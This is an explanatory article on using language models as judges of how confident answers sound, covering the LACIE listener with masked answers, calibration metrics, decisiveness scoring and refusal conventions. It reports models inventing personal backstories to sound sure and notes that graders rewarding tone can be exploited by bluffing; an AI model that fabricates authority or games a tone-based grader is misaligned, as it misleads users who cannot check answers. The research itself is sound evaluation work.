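# Judging a model's answers by their tone: listener models and graders that reward phrasing over content

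## Judging an answer by how confident it sounds

Researchers often use one language model as a judge, with a prompt that tells it to score, accept or compare another model's answers. They usually ask the judge whether an answer is right or helpful, but sometimes ask only how confident it sounds. They use these judgments of tone to measure overconfidence in language models and to train models to be less overconfident. Some judges also judge by tone when they are asked only about correctness.

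Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) asked the small open model Mistral-7B which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from Coolio's song "Gangsta's Paradise". The right answer is *Dangerous Minds*, but the model answered *I'm Your Woman* and expressed no doubt. Their study, *LACIE*, is about how to make models sound only as sure as they should. The table shows a shortened version of the model's answer between two made-up ones.

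| Answer | Judge of correctness | Judge of tone |
|---|---|---|
| "It was *Dangerous Minds*, no question." | accept | accept |
| "It was *I'm Your Woman*." | reject | accept |
| "No idea really, maybe *Dangerous Minds*?" | accept | reject |

A judge of correctness ranks the hedged answer above the confident mistake, and a judge of tone does the reverse. Someone who already knows the film can check the answer, but judges of tone usually imitate a person who doesn't know it and can only go by the wording.

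The speaker is the model whose answers the judge reads. A listener is a judge that stands in for someone who does not know the answer and must decide whether to believe it. A grader is a judge whose verdicts people use to rank, select or train models. A judge's quirks matter more when it is used as a grader, because a model can gain by exploiting them. One model can fill two roles. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used Mistral-7B as both a speaker and the listener, and had to hide the answer itself from the listener to keep it from approving its own replies.

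### What makes an answer sound sure

Explicit cues state a degree of certainty outright. They include numbers ("I am 100% confident") and epistemic markers, which are phrases that signal certainty or doubt without changing whether the claim is true. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) follows earlier linguists in sorting these markers into strengtheners, such as "very confidently", and weakeners, or hedges, such as "I'm not sure".

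Implicit cues signal certainty without stating it. They include an authoritative tone and extra detail, whether or not the detail is true. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models often invented personal experiences to back up an answer. One reply mentioned seeing a film "on the big screen in the theatre". Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Mistral-7B correctly answered December and added that it remembered reading about the event in school. After training, it gave the same answer with a rationale that ended in "Duh." The backstory and the "Duh" both make the answer sound certain, but a search for epistemic markers would miss them.

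An answer can also express doubt implicitly. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) give the example of naming alternatives, as in "either x or y", though they measure only explicit hedges.

Readers do not treat an answer with no confidence cue, such as a bare name or date, as neutral. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers with strengtheners. Models rarely add confidence markers unless a prompt tells them to, so plain answers are also the most common. Some prompts for judges of tone account for this. The one in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) asks for a score from 0 to 100 based on tone alone, tells the judge to set aside outside knowledge, and directs it to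 score a short, decisive answer near 100 even if it contains no word about confidence.

### Why wording persuades people who cannot check

People mostly ask a chatbot questions because they do not know the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied people in that position through a series of experiments with 301 participants. Each participant read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Many of the questions came from an exam-style test on which people without expertise do little better than chance, so participants had few ways to check the answers. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

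Rathi and colleagues went further and removed the answer. They used the sixty hardest geography questions from the trivia site Sporcle. Bilingual participants saw a question, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose between relying on the model and looking the answer up. Because they saw no answer, any difference in reliance between openings had to come from the phrasing.

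The usual explanation of why phrasing has this power goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) describes conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect one another to follow certain rules, or maxims. He grouped them under four headings: Quantity (say as much as the exchange needs), Quality (be truthful), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear). Quality, which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call the maxim of truthfulness, contains two narrower rules: do not say what you believe to be false, and do not say "that for which you lack adequate evidence."

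The rule about evidence matters most for tone. A hearer who assumes the speaker is following it will take a flat statement as a sign that the speaker has good grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* retells one of his examples. A driver mentions being low on petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a station around the corner. The driver infers that the passer-by has reason to think the station is open, though the passer-by hasn't said so. If the passer-by adds "but I don't know whether it is open", the driver can no longer infer this, but the original statement still stands. In much the same way, a hedge on a trivia answer withdraws the suggestion of good evidence but leaves the claim in place.

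Grice also described conflicts between the maxims. A speaker may be unable to give as much information as the hearer wants without going beyond the evidence. Someone who half remembers a film title is in this position, and the honest response is to hedge. Grice noted that a speaker who instead quietly breaks the rule about evidence is liable to mislead, which is a fair description of the reply about *I'm Your Woman*.

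Grice's simplest explanation for this trust was that speakers do in fact behave as hearers expect, because they learn to in childhood and because telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. This explanation does not carry over well to language models, which produce a fluent false sentence as easily as a true one, but readers still expect the same of them.

In Frank and Goodman's formal Rational Speech Acts model of 2012, speakers choose their words by working out how a listener will interpret them, and the listener picks from a fixed set of interpretations. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues loosened this model by using a language model as the listener, which can react to anything in the wording.

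It is less certain how closely any such listener resembles real people. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that users relied heavily on models' answers with or without markers of certainty, so a listener that rejects every hedged answer may be stricter than many readers. Rathi and colleagues found that the same bilingual participants were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than its English translation. A listener model that matches people reading English could therefore be wrong about people reading Japanese.

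### Scoring ten answers

A listener usually returns a number, its probability of accepting the answer. Suppose it reads ten answers and gives them these scores.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener's score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Right? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

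If the listener accepts everything above 0.5, it accepts six answers, of which four are right. The two wrong ones are false accepts. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 4/6, or 0.67. Recall is the share of right answers that the listener accepts. It accepts four of the five right answers among the ten, so recall is 0.80.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. It can be measured by sorting the answers into groups by score and comparing each group's average score with its accuracy. The six high scorers average 0.83, and 67% of them are right, a gap of about 16 points. The four low scorers average 0.26, and one of them is right, a gap of about one point. The calibration error is the mean of the two gaps, roughly 0.09. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compute it this way with nine groups, leaving out replies such as "I don't know" because they contain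 no answer to grade.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so it needs no cut-off. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. Answer 1 outscores all five wrong answers, answers 3 and 4 outscore four each, answer 6 outscores three, and answer 8 outscores two. That makes 18 of 25, or 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5.

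These measures can change independently. Halving every score in the table leaves AUROC at 0.72, because the order is the same, but calibration gets much worse and a listener with its cut-off at 0.5 accepts nothing. If the speaker instead delivers all ten answers in the same assured voice, so that each scores 0.9, recall rises to 1.0. Precision falls to 0.5, which is the speaker's accuracy, and AUROC also falls to 0.5, since the tone no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Recall on its own rewards bluffing, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concentrate on precision, which drops when the listener accepts a confident wrong answer.

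### Three uses of a judge of tone

One use of such judgments is to measure how decisive an answer sounds. Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would give to its being true, judging only from the response. They had Gemini Ultra, a Google model, estimate this probability using a few-shot prompt, which places worked examples, each pairing an input with the desired output, before the real task. The model follows the pattern in the examples without any change to its weights.

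They then compared decisiveness with intrinsic confidence, which is how consistently the speaker gives the same answer. The speaker answers the question twenty more times, and its intrinsic confidence is one minus the share of those answers that contradict the original. For a response with n claims, the score is:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model states without hedging that someone was born in 1961, so its decisiveness is 1, but eight of its twenty further answers give another year. Its intrinsic confidence is then 0.6, and so is its faithfulness. The true birth year doesn't affect either score, so a model that gives the same wrong year every time without hedging gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1. A good faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a model's tone tracks the truth, which is what calibration measures.

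Researchers still use the method, with newer judges. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adapts the prompt to score individual steps in a model's reasoning and uses Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge because its scores agreed best with human ratings. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instead tells the speaker to hedge with at most one epistemic marker per sentence and extracts the markers. This approach is easier to inspect but misses implicit cues.

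The listener can also act as a grader in training. In the LACIE method, the speaker writes several answers to one question, and the listener accepts or rejects each of them. Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects count as good, while wrong answers that it accepts count as the worst outcome. Training on these preferences pushes the speaker towards a tone that fits its knowledge, and human readers accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model.

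A judge asked which answer is correct may unintentionally respond to how the answers sound. In 2024, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* showed this in GPT-4o and four other models when confidence markers were added to the answers. Newer judges resist plain assertiveness much better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs in which the wrong answer was assertive and the right one hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 99% of the time, and the smaller open models gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B did so 92% and 93% of the time.

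Implicit cues remain a problem. Yin and colleagues also built pairs in which the wrong answer had invented citations and scholarly jargon, while the right answer was plain. Accuracy fell to 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71% for gpt-oss-120b and 51%, about chance, for Gemma 4. Harder questions are unlikely to explain the drop, because both sets of pairs come from the same question bank. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) similarly finds that signs of authority still sway this year's judges, although position bias, the tendency to favour an answer for its place in the order, has almost vanished.

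## A listener model that sees only the phrasing

LACIE's listener model reads a trivia question and a reply with the answer blanked out, then outputs the probability that it would accept the reply. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues needed these judgments for about 100,000 replies, ten for each of 10,000 questions, while their later test with people covered only 200. Most of the listener's strengths and weaknesses come from hiding the answer.

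### From question to verdict

The speaker model first answers questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia set with lists of accepted answers. Its prompt asks for one or two sentences that convey how confident it is and why it believes its answer. Without that request, it might give only a name, leaving the listener nothing to judge once the name is removed. The speaker answers each question ten times, and its replies differ because it picks its words with some randomness.

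A second prompt extracts the short answer from each reply, usually one to three words. In one of the prompt's three worked examples, the reply is a link to a survey, so the expected output is "NONE". A program then compares the extracted answer with TriviaQA's answer list to decide whether the reply is right. It also replaces every occurrence of the extracted answer in the reply with [ANSWER REMOVED].

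The listener receives the question, the masked reply and instructions that begin with "Pretend you know nothing about the world." The instructions tell it to accept an answer that sounds confident and reject any other, without considering whether the answer is right. They also say that the answer will be hidden and give one confident and one hesitant example. The listener must reply with just "yes" or "no".

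A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can get a score from this question as well as a verdict. They typically divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" gets 0.60 and "no" gets 0.15, the score is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues set the cut-off at the median score across the training data, which was 0.66 for Mistral-7B. The listener accepts replies that score higher and rejects the rest, so accepting a reply means only that it sounds surer than a typical reply from Mistral-7B. A reply that scores 0.60 is rejected even though the listener gives "yes" a higher probability than "no".

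The training method needs plenty of both accepted and rejected replies, and a cut-off of 0.5 would have accepted well over half. Using the median splits the replies evenly and adjusts the cut-off to the listener. When the team tried Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, as the listener, the cut-off was much higher than with Mistral-7B.

The drawback appears when the speaker is more assertive. The team also ran the Mistral-7B listener on replies from the chat versions of Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which are further trained for conversation. The listener accepted 98% of the right answers from each. Of the answers it accepted, 64% were right for the smaller model and 76% for the larger one, exactly the accuracy of each on the questions it answered. A listener that accepted nearly everything would produce these figures. The cut-off came from Mistral-7B's replies, and it probably did very little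 to sort the replies of the other two.

### The Pfeiffer answer before and after masking

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues print Mistral-7B's full answer about the Michelle Pfeiffer film and label it confident and incorrect. The last two rows of the table apply their masking rule to the answer to show what the listener sees.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from Coolio's "Gangsta's Paradise"? |
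| Speaker's reply | Michelle Pfeiffer's appearance in "I'm Your Woman" was boosted by the Coolio song "Gangsta's Paradise." |
| Extracted answer | I'm Your Woman |
| Masked reply | Michelle Pfeiffer's appearance in "[ANSWER REMOVED]" was boosted by the Coolio song "Gangsta's Paradise." |

The masked reply is a flat statement with no "I think" or "maybe". The actress, the singer and the song it mentions all come from the question, though they make the speaker sound knowledgeable. The speaker added only the title, which is masked. The listener can tell only that the speaker was willing to assert an answer, which, by Grice's rule about evidence, suggests that the speaker had grounds for it. The listener is also instructed to accept whatever sounds confident, which favors this reply.

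If the speaker had written the same sentence with *Dangerous Minds* in it, the right and wrong replies would be identical after masking, so the listener would give them the same score.

After training, the model gave a different wrong answer to this question. Its reply guessed a Batman film, then included statements that it was not too sure and didn't know what the film was about. Masking removes the guess but leaves all of these expressions of doubt, so the listener model can reasonably reject the reply, as a person who didn't know the answer probably would have.

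### Why the instructions were not enough

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a listener shown the whole reply had difficulty following instructions to ignore what it knew, especially when the same model was both speaker and listener. In that case, the listener accepted most replies when nothing was masked. They describe this as a qualitative observation and give no acceptance rates with and without masking, so the size of the effect is unknown.

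This probably happens because a model judging its own answer has the same gaps and associations that led it to give that answer. Mistral-7B wrote *I'm Your Woman* because that title seemed a likely continuation of the question, and the title will probably still seem likely when the same model is the listener. The team links this to earlier findings that models acting as evaluators tend to favour their own outputs.

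A listener model with information about the film might reject the Pfeiffer reply because the title is wrong. That rejection would be correct but useless for judging tone, because someone who doesn't know the film would have no such reason to object.

Mistral-7B may have been poorly suited to pretending not to know what it knows, because the listener was the base version, which has no extra training in following instructions. Two studies from 2026 tested whether newer models can set aside what they know. Neither used a listener of this kind, but the results suggest that newer models still have trouble doing this.

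Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play game characters who were present when someone else said something they could not hear or understand. The model could read the speech in its input, but the character was not supposed to know what was said. Zhang paired each scene with another that differed only in the hidden fact, to subtract lucky guesses. Across eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, characters revealed speech they could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech they could not hear at a rate 72 points above.

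When asked outside the role-play, ten of the eleven models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes that the character did not understand the language. Adding a sentence to the scene saying the character didn't speak the language cut the leak by 33 points on average, but six models still had leaks of 39 to 69 points.

The strongest commercial models did much better, and five of the six that Zhang tested rarely leaked. But how much they leaked sometimes depended on the format of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not leak in one version of the hearing test, but it leaked at 21 points when Zhang changed the system prompt, character description, scene layout and question together.

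Removing the hidden content from the input worked far better. Zhang replaced each hidden event with a note of what the character could still observe, such as someone putting an object away. The average leak in the open-weight models fell from 61 points to zero, and characters still used the information they were allowed to have. Deleting the event also stopped the leak, but in the four models Zhang compared, characters then reported the observable part only 32% of the time, against 100% with the note. LACIE's placeholder similarly hides the answer but keeps the rest of the sentence readable, so the listener can still judge the phrasing.

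Role-play differs from the listener's task because a character has to talk and a listener has to give a score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested scoring in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* by having models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure items, including supplements, household chemicals and brands. Each respondent rated a real item and an invented one with a similar name, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb", on a scale from 1 to 7. If the models could set aside what they knew, the two ratings should have matched.

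Real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented twins, and the gap appeared in all five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models tested. The gap is small compared with the difference of at least 2.8 points between good and bad items when respondents were playing experts. Lee and colleagues say some of it may come from how the real names look rather than from what the models know about them.

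Two of their other findings matter more for anyone building a listener. In a separate test of two of the models, when a respondent was told it had never heard of a real item, it never claimed to know the item. Asking a listener whether it is ignoring the answer would therefore be a poor check. The other finding was that items with a bad record scored below their twins on questions about safety, but above them on less direct questions, such as willingness to buy from a company. The two effects nearly cancelled out on average. A listener's average acceptance rate could likewise look normal while its knowledge raised some scores and lowered others.

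### What masking leaves behind

Hiding the answer from the listener is a stronger safeguard than an instruction, but the listener can still get clues from the rest of the reply. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not measure how much a masked reply reveals, so what follows is inference from their method and printed examples.

The listener still sees the question, so it may be able to tell how easy the question is. A model that knows about films can come up with *Dangerous Minds* itself, even though it can't compare this with the speaker's masked answer. A flat, assured reply to a question about the capital of the USA seems trustworthy whatever the masked answer is. If the listener reasons this way, its score reflects both the speaker's tone and the question's difficulty. Speakers get more easy questions right, so the listener could then separate right answers from wrong ones a little better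 than it could from tone alone. People use the question in the same way, so this may make the listener more realistic, but the score is then not a pure measure of phrasing.

Details in the reply can also give the answer away. In one printed example, the speaker guessed that the footballer Bobby Moore wore number 1 and explained that goalkeepers traditionally wear that number. Masking removes the 1 but keeps the explanation, and anyone who follows football can fill in the gap. They would also know that Moore was a defender, so the guess must be wrong. This doesn't change the correct verdict, because the speaker said it was guessing and the listener should reject the reply on tone alone. But the example doesn't show whether the listener relied on the tone or the explanation.

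Mistral-7B's reply about Diana Ross's album *Diana* is more troublesome. Asked which US number one came from the album, the model correctly named "Upside Down" but said the album had two other number ones, "I'm Coming Out" and "My Old Piano". Neither topped the US chart. Masking hides the correct answer but leaves these false details in view, so a listener that knew the charts might reject the reply even though the answer was right and the tone was confident.

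Exact matching can also fail, because the program removes only the string that the extraction step returned, and a reply may refer to the same thing in another form. These invented replies show three ways this could happen.

| Reply | Extracted answer | Masked reply |
|---|---|---|
| It was Edmund Barton. Barton took office in 1901. | Edmund Barton | It was [ANSWER REMOVED]. Barton took office in 1901. |
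| Six. He always wore number 6. | Six | [ANSWER REMOVED]. He always wore number 6. |
| He wore 1. I'm 100% sure. | 1 | He wore [ANSWER REMOVED]. I'm [ANSWER REMOVED]00% sure. |

In the first two rows, the listener can still read the answer. The error in the third row would happen only if the program replaced the string inside longer numbers, and it damages the phrase that shows the speaker's confidence. Short numerical answers are the most vulnerable to this error, which matching whole words would prevent. A second model could look for abbreviations and partial names, though it can also make mistakes.

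The listener's prompt may also leak the answer through a line labelled "Final answer", which comes after the masked reply and has a slot for the program to fill. The two worked examples have no such line, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues do not explain what goes into the slot. The instructions say that the answer will be hidden, which suggests that the slot holds the placeholder too. If it held the extracted answer, the masking would be pointless, so anyone who reuses the prompt should check this first.

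### A reader who knows nothing

The main argument for this design is that it models the people most likely to be misled by a confident mistake, those who don't already know the answer. For roughly the same reason, when Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their method on people, they asked each participant how well they knew the answer and left out replies where the participant already knew it. This removed 21 of the 100 replies from the untrained model and 22 of the 100 from the trained one.

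The listener also responds to cues that nobody listed in advance. When asked for the year of the Battle of Britain, one speaker answered 1940 and said it based its answer on extensive study of the Second World War. This claim makes the answer sound authoritative, but a list of epistemic markers would miss it.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a single probability does not show what produced it. The listener may be responding to the boast, the length of the reply or the difficulty of the question. The listener also cannot distinguish a true backstory from a false one. A language model has not studied the war the way a person has, but its claim to have done so can raise the score just as a real historian's would.

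The listener may not resemble a real person who doesn't know the answer. Participants in the human study saw the answer, and people with no firm knowledge can still find some answers more plausible than others. Someone who had never heard of *Dangerous Minds* might still doubt a reply that named a film from the 1940s, decades before the song. The masked listener can't do this, so it has less to judge by than almost any actual user. Participants were also told to reject an answer if they thought it less than 50% likely to be right, whereas the listener had to decide whether the reply sounded confident.

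A listener with partial knowledge would be more realistic, but it is hard to build. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that language models struggle to "unknow" facts when they simulate less educated users. It describes an approach, still under development, in which a second model estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and the simulated user draws on that fact with that probability. Such a listener might recognise a famous film title and miss an obscure one, as people do. But it would need to see the answer, which would bring back the problem that masking was meant to solve.

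The more serious objection is that the listener's approval carries no information about truth except what the speaker put into its wording. Let *Q* be the question, *W* the masked reply, *A* the listener's decision and *C* whether the answer is correct. Provided that the program has masked the answer properly, the listener works out *A* from *Q* and *W* alone, so

P(C | Q, W, A) = P(C | Q, W)

Once we know the question and the masked reply, the listener's acceptance gives us no further information about whether the answer is right. A better listener could read the wording more skilfully, but it would still be limited to the information in the question and the masked reply. The two versions of the Pfeiffer reply, one with the right film and one with the wrong film, are the extreme case, because their wording is identical once the film is masked.

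In a test on 1,000 new questions, the listener accepted about 620 of the untrained Mistral-7B's replies, and about 250 of those were wrong. The listener was supposed to accept replies that sounded confident, and Mistral-7B often sounded confident when it was wrong, so these errors don't show that the listener failed at its task.

LACIE avoids the worst of this problem because it uses TriviaQA's list of accepted answers, rather than the listener, to determine whether an answer is correct. Training combines that result with whether the listener accepted the answer. The objection applies fully to anyone who measures quality by the listener's acceptance alone.

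## How the examples in a judge's prompt shape its scores

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues told their listener to accept any masked reply that sounds confident. They wrote two examples by hand instead of defining "confident".

| Masked reply | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "I'm 100% sure that [ANSWER REMOVED] wrote Paradise Lost." | yes |
| "I have no idea but I will randomly guess [ANSWER REMOVED]." | no |

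The examples show the listener what the placeholder looks like and that a verdict is a single word. This probably matters more than usual because the listener is a base model, which mostly continues the pattern in its prompt. Both examples use the same question, so only the wording can explain why the verdicts differ.

Most real replies, such as Mistral-7B's flat statement about the Pfeiffer film, fall somewhere between these two examples. Because the accepted example expresses total certainty and the rejected one total ignorance, the listener could reasonably reject a flat statement as not confident enough, or accept anything short of total ignorance. The examples also don't show how to treat "I believe", an invented memory or a paragraph of scholarly detail.

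Setting the cut-off at the median score solves part of this problem. If the examples raise every score by 0.1, the median also rises by 0.1, and every verdict stays the same. But a median cut-off doesn't help if the examples change the order of the scores, for instance by leading the listener to rank replies that include a percentage above those that don't.

The people in the human study also practised on clear-cut cases, and to qualify they had to judge four of them correctly, two plainly confident and two plainly not. But they had more guidance, because they were also given the 50% rule for replies in the middle and a table of points. They gained 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, and lost 1 point for accepting a wrong answer or 0.5 for rejecting a right one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, accepting it earns 2*p* − 1 points on average and rejecting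 it earns 1 − 1.5*p*, so accepting is better only when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. The two thresholds differ slightly, but participants could use either one to decide on a half-confident reply.

The examples lack the "Final answer" line, which may cause a second problem. A base model relies on the layout of its examples, and here the layout changes right before the model has to respond. Adding the line to both examples would fix this.

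### Putting a number on decisiveness

Yona and colleagues needed finer scores than "yes" and "no", because they wanted to compare a model's tone with its intrinsic confidence, which runs from 0 to 1. Earlier work had only recorded whether an answer contained a hedge, which puts "I'm almost sure" in the same category as "I have no idea". Their measure, decisiveness, gives a claim *A* in a response *R* to a question *Q* the score

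dec(*A*; *R*, *Q*) = Pr[*A* is true | *R*, *Q*]

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to a claim being true, based on the response alone. Readers differ, so "I think" has no single correct score, which is why Yona and colleagues call the measure *perceived* decisiveness. Anyone who uses a model as the judge has to decide which reader it should imitate, and the examples in the prompt are one way to specify that reader.

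The team first asked a model whether a statement was decisive and used the probability of a positive answer as the score, which is close to the listener's method. This worked less well, and not every commercial model gives access to the probabilities. They then asked Gemini Ultra for a number directly and showed it four scored answers to one question about the *Criminal Minds* episode in which JJ becomes a profiler.

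Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the same four answers in their prompt for *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. The table gives each answer's score.

| Answer, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| I think it's season 6, episode 2. | 0.8 |
| It's either the first or the second episode of season 6. | 0.5 |
| I'm not really sure, but I think it may be episode 2. | 0.6 |
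| I don't know which episode you're referring to. | 0.0 |

The prompt from Yona and colleagues differs on the last answer, which it scores 1.0.

Neither prompt includes a plain answer such as "Season 6, episode 2", although models mostly answer this way. In the 2024 prompt, the only example with a score of 1.0 is the refusal. A judge that followed the examples too literally might link the top score with refusing to answer instead of with unhedged statements. Gemini Ultra seems not to have done this, since it gave high scores to the unhedged answers that models produced by default.

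The hedged answers in the *Criminal Minds* examples all score between 0.5 and 0.8, so the examples don't show what score a very doubtful claim should get. People often use the lower part of the scale. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists average ratings for 17 phrases from Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of the probabilities that various phrases convey to people. Eight are below 0.25, including "unlikely" at 0.21 and "almost no chance" at 0.07. A judge guided by the examples might be less likely to give scores that low.

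The answer that names two episodes scores 0.5, lower than the answer with three separate hedges. This makes sense if the judge is estimating probabilities, because a reader who hears "the first or the second" should split their belief evenly between the two. Yona and colleagues say they focus on explicit hedges, but in this example the speaker expresses doubt only by naming alternatives, so their judge may have responded to some implicit cues as well.

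Yona and colleagues asked the judge how likely the claim was to be true, while Ji and colleagues, using the same answers, asked how certain the speaker was. These ratings can differ when a speaker insists too much. "I'm 100% sure" expresses more certainty than a plain answer, but Rathi and colleagues found that people rely on plain answers more. Unlike the masked listener prompt, both teams' prompts showed the judge the claim, so the judge's own knowledge could also have affected its scores.

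### What score should a refusal get?

A refusal such as "I don't know" makes no claim about the answer, so the definition of decisiveness doesn't give it a score. Scoring refusals as 1.0 or 0.0 is a convention, but the choice can change the results a lot. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the questions, and its other answers have an average decisiveness of *d*. Its overall average is (1 − *r*)*d* + *r* if refusals score 1.0 and (1 − *r*)*d* if they score 0.0, a difference of *r*.

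Ji and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of questions that covers many obscure people and works. The model refused 42.8% of the questions at first and 55.8% after they adjusted it to express more doubt when it was unsure. Suppose its other answers had an average decisiveness of 0.80 both times.

| How refusals count | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 1.0 | 0.886 | 0.912 | +0.026 |
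| As 0.0 | 0.458 | 0.354 | −0.104 |
| Left out | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |

In this calculation, the model only refuses more often, but it looks more decisive under one rule and much less decisive under the other.

Yona and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving refusals out of their reported scores. The models refused 1% of questions under a plain prompt, 3% when told to give a less specific answer if unsure, and 8% to 10% under the two prompts that asked them to hedge. This keeps the convention for scoring refusals from distorting the average, but the average then covers fewer questions, and probably easier ones.

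If refusals had been included, a model that refused every question would have received a perfect faithfulness score. Intrinsic confidence depends on contradictions between answers, and the prompt that looks for them treats a refusal as contradicting nothing, so a refusal would have an intrinsic confidence of 1. Its decisiveness would also be 1, giving a faithfulness of 1 − |1 − 1| = 1. If refusals had a decisiveness of 0.0, as in the prompt from Ji and colleagues, the same model would get 0.

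Each rule suits some purposes. Ji and colleagues define uncertainty by how much a listener would believe a particular claim, and "I don't know" gives a listener no reason to believe any claim. Liu and colleagues kept the 1.0 rule and included some unanswerable questions in their tests. "There is not enough information" is a definite and correct reply to those questions, and their prompt gives it as an example scored 1.0.

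The rule also depends on the judge recognising a refusal. Liu and colleagues print a case in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was asked who wrote *The New Troy* (the reference answer is Alexandre Dumas). The model replied that the author was uncertain and that the title might refer to various works. Its further answers were much the same, so its intrinsic confidence was 1.0. The judge scored the reply's decisiveness at 0.35, as if it were a hedged claim, so its faithfulness was also 0.35. If the judge had treated the reply as a refusal, its faithfulness would have been 1.0.

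The convention may also have affected which questions Ji and colleagues used to find a direction in a model's internal activations that controls how much doubt it expresses. They compared questions with an uncertainty score (one minus decisiveness, averaged over several sampled answers) of at least 0.9 with questions that scored at most 0.05. The hedged answers in their prompt have uncertainties of 0.2 to 0.5. If the judge kept hedges in that range and gave refusals an uncertainty of 1, a question with ten sampled answers could reach 0.9 only if at least eight of them were refusals.

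In that case, the "uncertain" group would have consisted mainly of refusals, and the direction might represent refusing to answer as much as hedging. The rise in refusals on PopQA fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the judge had scored refusals 1.0, the same questions would have gone into the "certain" group.

Ji and colleagues checked that their results held up with other scoring methods. They replaced the judge, Llama-3.1-70B, with two other models, and also tried a method with no judge, which measured how similar each answer was to a list of typical expressions of uncertainty. The directions were very similar in the middle and later layers of the model. But if all the judges used the same prompt, their agreement is weak evidence about the effect of the refusal rule. The list of typical expressions also includes "I simply don't know" and "Not a clue", so the method without a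 judge treats refusals as highly uncertain too.

### Checking the scores against people

Yona and colleagues tested their judge on 100 answers from their experiments, rewriting each one to include a hedging phrase such as "highly likely". They compared the judge's average score for each phrase with the probabilities that people had given it in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. They report that the two generally agree, but give no correlation. The 0.97 correlation in their paper is for intrinsic confidence, where they compared the judge's decisions about contradictions with their own.

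Liu, Yona and colleagues later ran a larger version of the test. They rewrote 300 answers to PopQA questions, each with a hedge from the same survey. They tried seven judge models with several versions of the instructions and examples, and compared each judge's scores with people's average rating of the hedge. The table compares the best combination, which used Gemini-2.0-Flash, with the 2024 set-up. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rankings agree.

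| Set-up | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Revised (2025) | 0.665 | 0.643 |
| Original (2024) | 0.210 | 0.063 |

A Spearman correlation of 0.063 means the judge's ranking of the answers was almost unrelated to people's ranking of the hedges. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03, which would make the correlation unlikely to be pure chance. With 300 independent scores, however, the p-value would be about 0.28. Getting 0.03 would take about 1,200 scores, so the researchers may have scored each answer several times.

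The improvement may not come from the new examples, because much else changed too. In the 2024 set-up, one prompt extracted the claim and scored it, and the judge saw the question. Liu and colleagues split these steps into two prompts and left out the question. They also asked for "linguistic assertiveness" instead of the probability that the claim is true, and used more than ten scored examples instead of four, with scores ranging from 0.011 to 1.0. Gemini Ultra, the original judge, isn't among the models they list as candidates, so they may have run the old prompt on a model it was not written for.

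The comparison also favours the revised set-up in two ways. Liu and colleagues chose it because it did best on these tests, so some of its lead may be luck. The new prompt contains part of the answer key, because four of its examples use hedges from the survey, with scores that nearly match the survey averages.

| Hedge in the example | Score in the prompt | Survey average |
|---|---|---|
| little chance | 0.129 | 0.129 |
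| we doubt | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| probably | 0.689 | 0.687 |
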